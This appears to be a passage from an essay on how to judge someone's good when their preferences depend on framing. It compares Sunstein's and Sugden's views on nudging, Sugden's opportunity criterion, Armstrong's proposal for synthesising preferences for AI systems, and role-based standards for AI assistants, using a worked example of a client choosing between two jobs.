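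Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, disagreed about a patient called Thomas, who has to decide whether to have an operation. The economist Jason Collins quotes from their exchange in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. Whether the doctor steers Thomas towards the operation or away from it, he follows the advice and is happy with his decision. We can't judge the advice by his earlier preferences if he was undecided, and if we judge it by his later ones, we will approve whatever the doctor recommended.

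Sugden argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the phrase. The first covers a wide range of nudges but no longer distinguishes them from paternalism. The second makes it meaningful to say that people want the choices they are nudged towards, but it covers far fewer cases than Thaler and Sunstein intend.

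Another possibility is to use the judgement Thomas would make if he were free of errors. Economists have tried to calculate such judgements. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for an unconscious patient who had earlier given conflicting answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. The doctor estimates how far the patient misjudged probabilities and gave extra weight to losses, removes both effects, and chooses the treatment that the corrected answers favour.

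Infante and colleagues object that this kind of correction assumes an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists who rely on this agent assume it has a consistent ranking without explaining how it reasons its way to one. If the patient's dread of losing the use of a hand reflects something the patient cares about rather than a distortion, the corrected ranking reflects the doctor's theory more than the patient's preferences.

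*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends this approach without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, however the person reached them. That avoids the psychological objection, but attitudes can fit together in more than one way, as the gambler's choice and prices could have. The client would be just as consistent with an income weight of 0.4 as with one of 0.6.

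Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, replied to Sugden by separating easy cases from hard ones. In the easy cases, a nudge helps people get what they already clearly prefer, much as a signpost does, or helps them resist a temptation they want to resist. Cases like Thomas's are harder because he would be content with the result of either nudge. For these, Sunstein suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what people typically choose when they are informed and choosing actively.

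Sugden took Sunstein to be relying on the preferences people actually have afterwards, not on those of an inner agent. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), an outline of Sugden's reply, explains that what matters is whether preferences depend on context, not whether people hold them before or after. Preferences that depend on context can't be used to choose the context. Thomas prefers to have the operation when the doctor emphasises its benefits and to avoid it when the doctor emphasises its risks, so neither preference can settle what the doctor should emphasise.

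Asking well-informed patients what they would choose may still help. If nine in ten chose the operation whether they heard about the benefits or the risks first, Thomas's doctor would have a good reason to recommend it. But if most chose it after hearing about the benefits first and most refused it after hearing about the risks first, their choices would depend on the order, just as Thomas's does. Even a clear majority would be only indirect evidence of what Thomas wants. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) proposed that regulators adopt a working presumption in favour of respecting people's choices, but this can't help a doctor whose description of the operation influences the choice.

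### Valuing opportunity

Sugden's proposal doesn't require anyone to work out which of a person's preferences is right. Jason Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden's book tries to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one. A utilitarian planner tries to make people's lives go as well as possible overall, while a contractarian looks for arrangements that each person could accept as being to their own advantage.

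Sugden thinks people can accept having more opportunity on these terms, even if their preferences are inconsistent or change from day to day. The basic idea is simple. If one set of options contains everything in another set, and perhaps more, it is at least as good for the person:

{job A, job B} is at least as good as {job A}, whatever the client turns out to want.

Sugden's standard works well for the fox and the grapes. The fox has lost something by that standard even though he has stopped wanting the grapes, because he couldn't have them if he changed his mind. For the same reason, a cafeteria that stopped selling cake would give its customers less, even if they soon forgot about the cake.

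However, more options don't always help. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who chooses strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. And Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. We could treat the power to bind herself as one more opportunity, but if she uses it, her later self has fewer options. Someone then has to decide whether her earlier or later self's opportunities matter more, which is close to deciding which self to serve.

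The rule also can't rank a set containing only job A against one containing only job B, because neither contains the other. It gives little guidance on which job an adviser should discuss first, since both remain available whichever job comes first. But by this rule, an adviser acts wrongly if he lets the deadline for job B pass because he has already decided that job A would suit the client.

### Building a preference from its parts

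Armstrong accepts that people lack a complete and consistent set of preferences, but proposes building one for an AI system to act on. A mathematical result shows that observing what people do isn't enough to do this. A person who always picks the option with the highest value of some reward function *R* behaves exactly like one who always picks the option with the lowest value of −*R*. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether someone is perfectly good at getting what they want or perfectly bad at it. As Armstrong explains in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, so we also have to make assumptions about when people act rationally.

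Suppose a man who is shy when sober drinks four glasses of wine and tells a friend he loves her. The wine may have made him say something he didn't mean, or given him the courage to say what he meant. His words fit both explanations, so whether his drunken behaviour shows his true values depends on what we assume about drink. Armstrong notes that people largely agree that being drunk impairs rationality, and suggests giving an AI system the assumptions people already use to interpret each other. He calls these assumptions normative because choosing them is partly a choice about what should count as someone's preferences.

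In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong describes a process that would start with partial preferences, which compare outcomes within a small mental model of part of the world. For example, someone imagines going to a film and would rather go with a friend than alone. The rest of the world could be very different without affecting that preference. The process would correct preferences that depend on false beliefs and combine the results into a single utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

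By default, the method adds together preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. It combines preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, so that no single one is sacrificed too much. People's preferences about their preferences can change both defaults. For instance, if someone wants to be less ruled by short-term temptations, the method can give their long-term aims more weight.

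A simplified version with the client's original scores for income and family life (8 and 3 for job A, 4 and 7 for job B) shows how much the result depends on the rules for combining preferences.

| Rule for combining the client's scores | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 11 | 11 |
| Use only the lower one | 3 | 4 |
| Add them, but multiply income by 1.5 because she wishes she were more ambitious | 15 | 13 |

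The jobs tie under the first rule, job B wins under the second and job A wins under the third. Armstrong doesn't claim any one method is correct. He wants an adequate result that respects what the person cares about and would not become disastrous if the method changed slightly. By that standard, either job might be adequate for the client.

He also wants the result to stay reasonably close to where the person started, whereas coherent extrapolated volition could take her far from her present outlook. He is wary of reflective equilibrium because someone could reach it by discarding most of what she cares about, since a person who wanted only one simple thing would be very consistent.

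A critic who commented on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that learning the assumptions people use to interpret each other is no easier than learning their preferences, because we have to infer both from a brain we don't fully understand. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier but thought it could be done. He wants to look at how people model situations and which outcomes they label as better or worse, not just at what they do. The critic thought this was promising but doubted that neuroscience could do it within ten years.

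Better brain scans might still not settle the client's choice. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that, of the four ways he thinks human values are messy, the hardest to deal with is that they are underdefined. His example is an elected leader who starts acting like a dictator. People may have firm views about resisting tyranny and about tolerating election results they dislike, but no view about a case that has features of both. The view they form may depend on the order in which they hear the facts. People generally agree to discount what someone says after a bottle of whisky, but they don't similarly agree that talking about money first impairs judgement more than talking about family first.

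### Using a different standard

A more radical response is to stop using preferences as the standard. Satisfying preferences is a common goal in AI development, and the Munich research institute IEAI (2026) finds it in reward modelling and in training on human feedback. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They say that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that those preferences change over time and between contexts. They think learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a single scale, but can't guide an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life.

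"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should do what a good assistant would do. The people affected by these systems would negotiate the standards, which could differ between systems. An AI careers adviser might have to disclose any commission, tell the truth about the jobs, discuss both income and family, and warn clients that the order of the conversation could affect their choice.

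One objection is that a good assistant helps people get what they want, so any description of the role brings preferences back in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that standards can also cover cases where a person's wants are unsettled. A good adviser can present both jobs fairly without first finding out which one the client really prefers. But people still have to agree on the standards, and their views about what is fair may depend on how they are asked. This problem may be smaller for standards than for personal preferences, because people who disagree about money and family can often agree that an adviser shouldn't lie.

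Someone who thinks well-being is objective can go further and ask which job would be better for the client, whatever she comes to want. According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman argues that satisfying a person's preferences, even informed and rational ones, is not what makes their life go well. He thinks preferences are often good evidence about well-being because people usually have some idea of what is good for them. If two preferences conflict, we could look for better evidence instead of working out which is genuine.

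Asking people how happy they are could provide that evidence, but Infante and colleagues point out that the answers can depend on what people have just been thinking about. A client who has spent half an hour discussing her children may give more weight to family life when she rates her overall satisfaction. Bernheim, who proposed P\* with Rangel, also argues that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties.

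An objective list of goods, such as health, friendship and achievement, doesn't rely on the client's answers, but it also needs weights. With weights of 0.3 for income and 0.7 for family life, job B scores 6.1 and job A scores 4.5. The client could accept all the facts about the jobs and still ask why those weights should apply to her. A theory that treats career success and family life as goods that can't be ranked against each other also leaves the choice open.

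### What each proposal tells the client

Applied to a client who could see either honest adviser, the proposals give different kinds of answer.

| Proposal | Does it choose between job A and job B? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across frames | No, but it rules out job C if we exclude the hospital story | It gives no guidance when frames conflict |
| Her own judgement | No, because she is torn beforehand and happy with either job afterwards | Asking what informed people choose may give an answer, but it relies on other people's preferences |
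| Opportunity | No, but it favours keeping both offers open | It doesn't help her choose, or help someone who wants fewer options |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Usually | The designers' assumptions can decide the result |
| Standards for advisers | No, but it can show whether an adviser treated her well | People have to agree on the standards |
| Objective well-being | Yes, if the theory ranks income against family life | She may not accept the theory's ranking |

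The proposals that can choose a job for the client add something she didn't supply. That isn't always a reason to reject them. If Armstrong's method picked job B because of a rule she had read and agreed to, she might reasonably prefer that choice to another month of indecision. She would have more reason to complain if the adviser told her the method had discovered what she wanted all along.

The proposals that don't choose a job can still improve how she decides. An adviser could rule out job C, ask both employers for more time and discuss both subjects. He could also tell her that many people's priorities shift depending on which subject is discussed first. The warning would also frame her choice, and she might react by leaning towards whichever job he had mentioned second. But she would know that the order might be influencing her, and could take that into account.

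She might also be happy to toss a coin. P\* rules out neither job, and with a coin nobody has to claim to know her better than she knows herself. If it landed on job A, she might be disappointed. That would be worth noticing, although a feeling prompted by the toss could be as temporary as one prompted by an adviser.

An unconscious patient can't toss a coin or ask for more time. If the patient's earlier answers favoured surgery when the questions mentioned survival and opposed it when they mentioned death, P\* doesn't rank the treatments. The doctor still has to decide whether to operate, and doing nothing is also a choice. Hospitals can agree in advance on who decides and what evidence to use, so that the outcome doesn't depend on which doctor is on duty. They can also record that the patient's answers conflicted, instead of telling the family that the patient wanted surgery.
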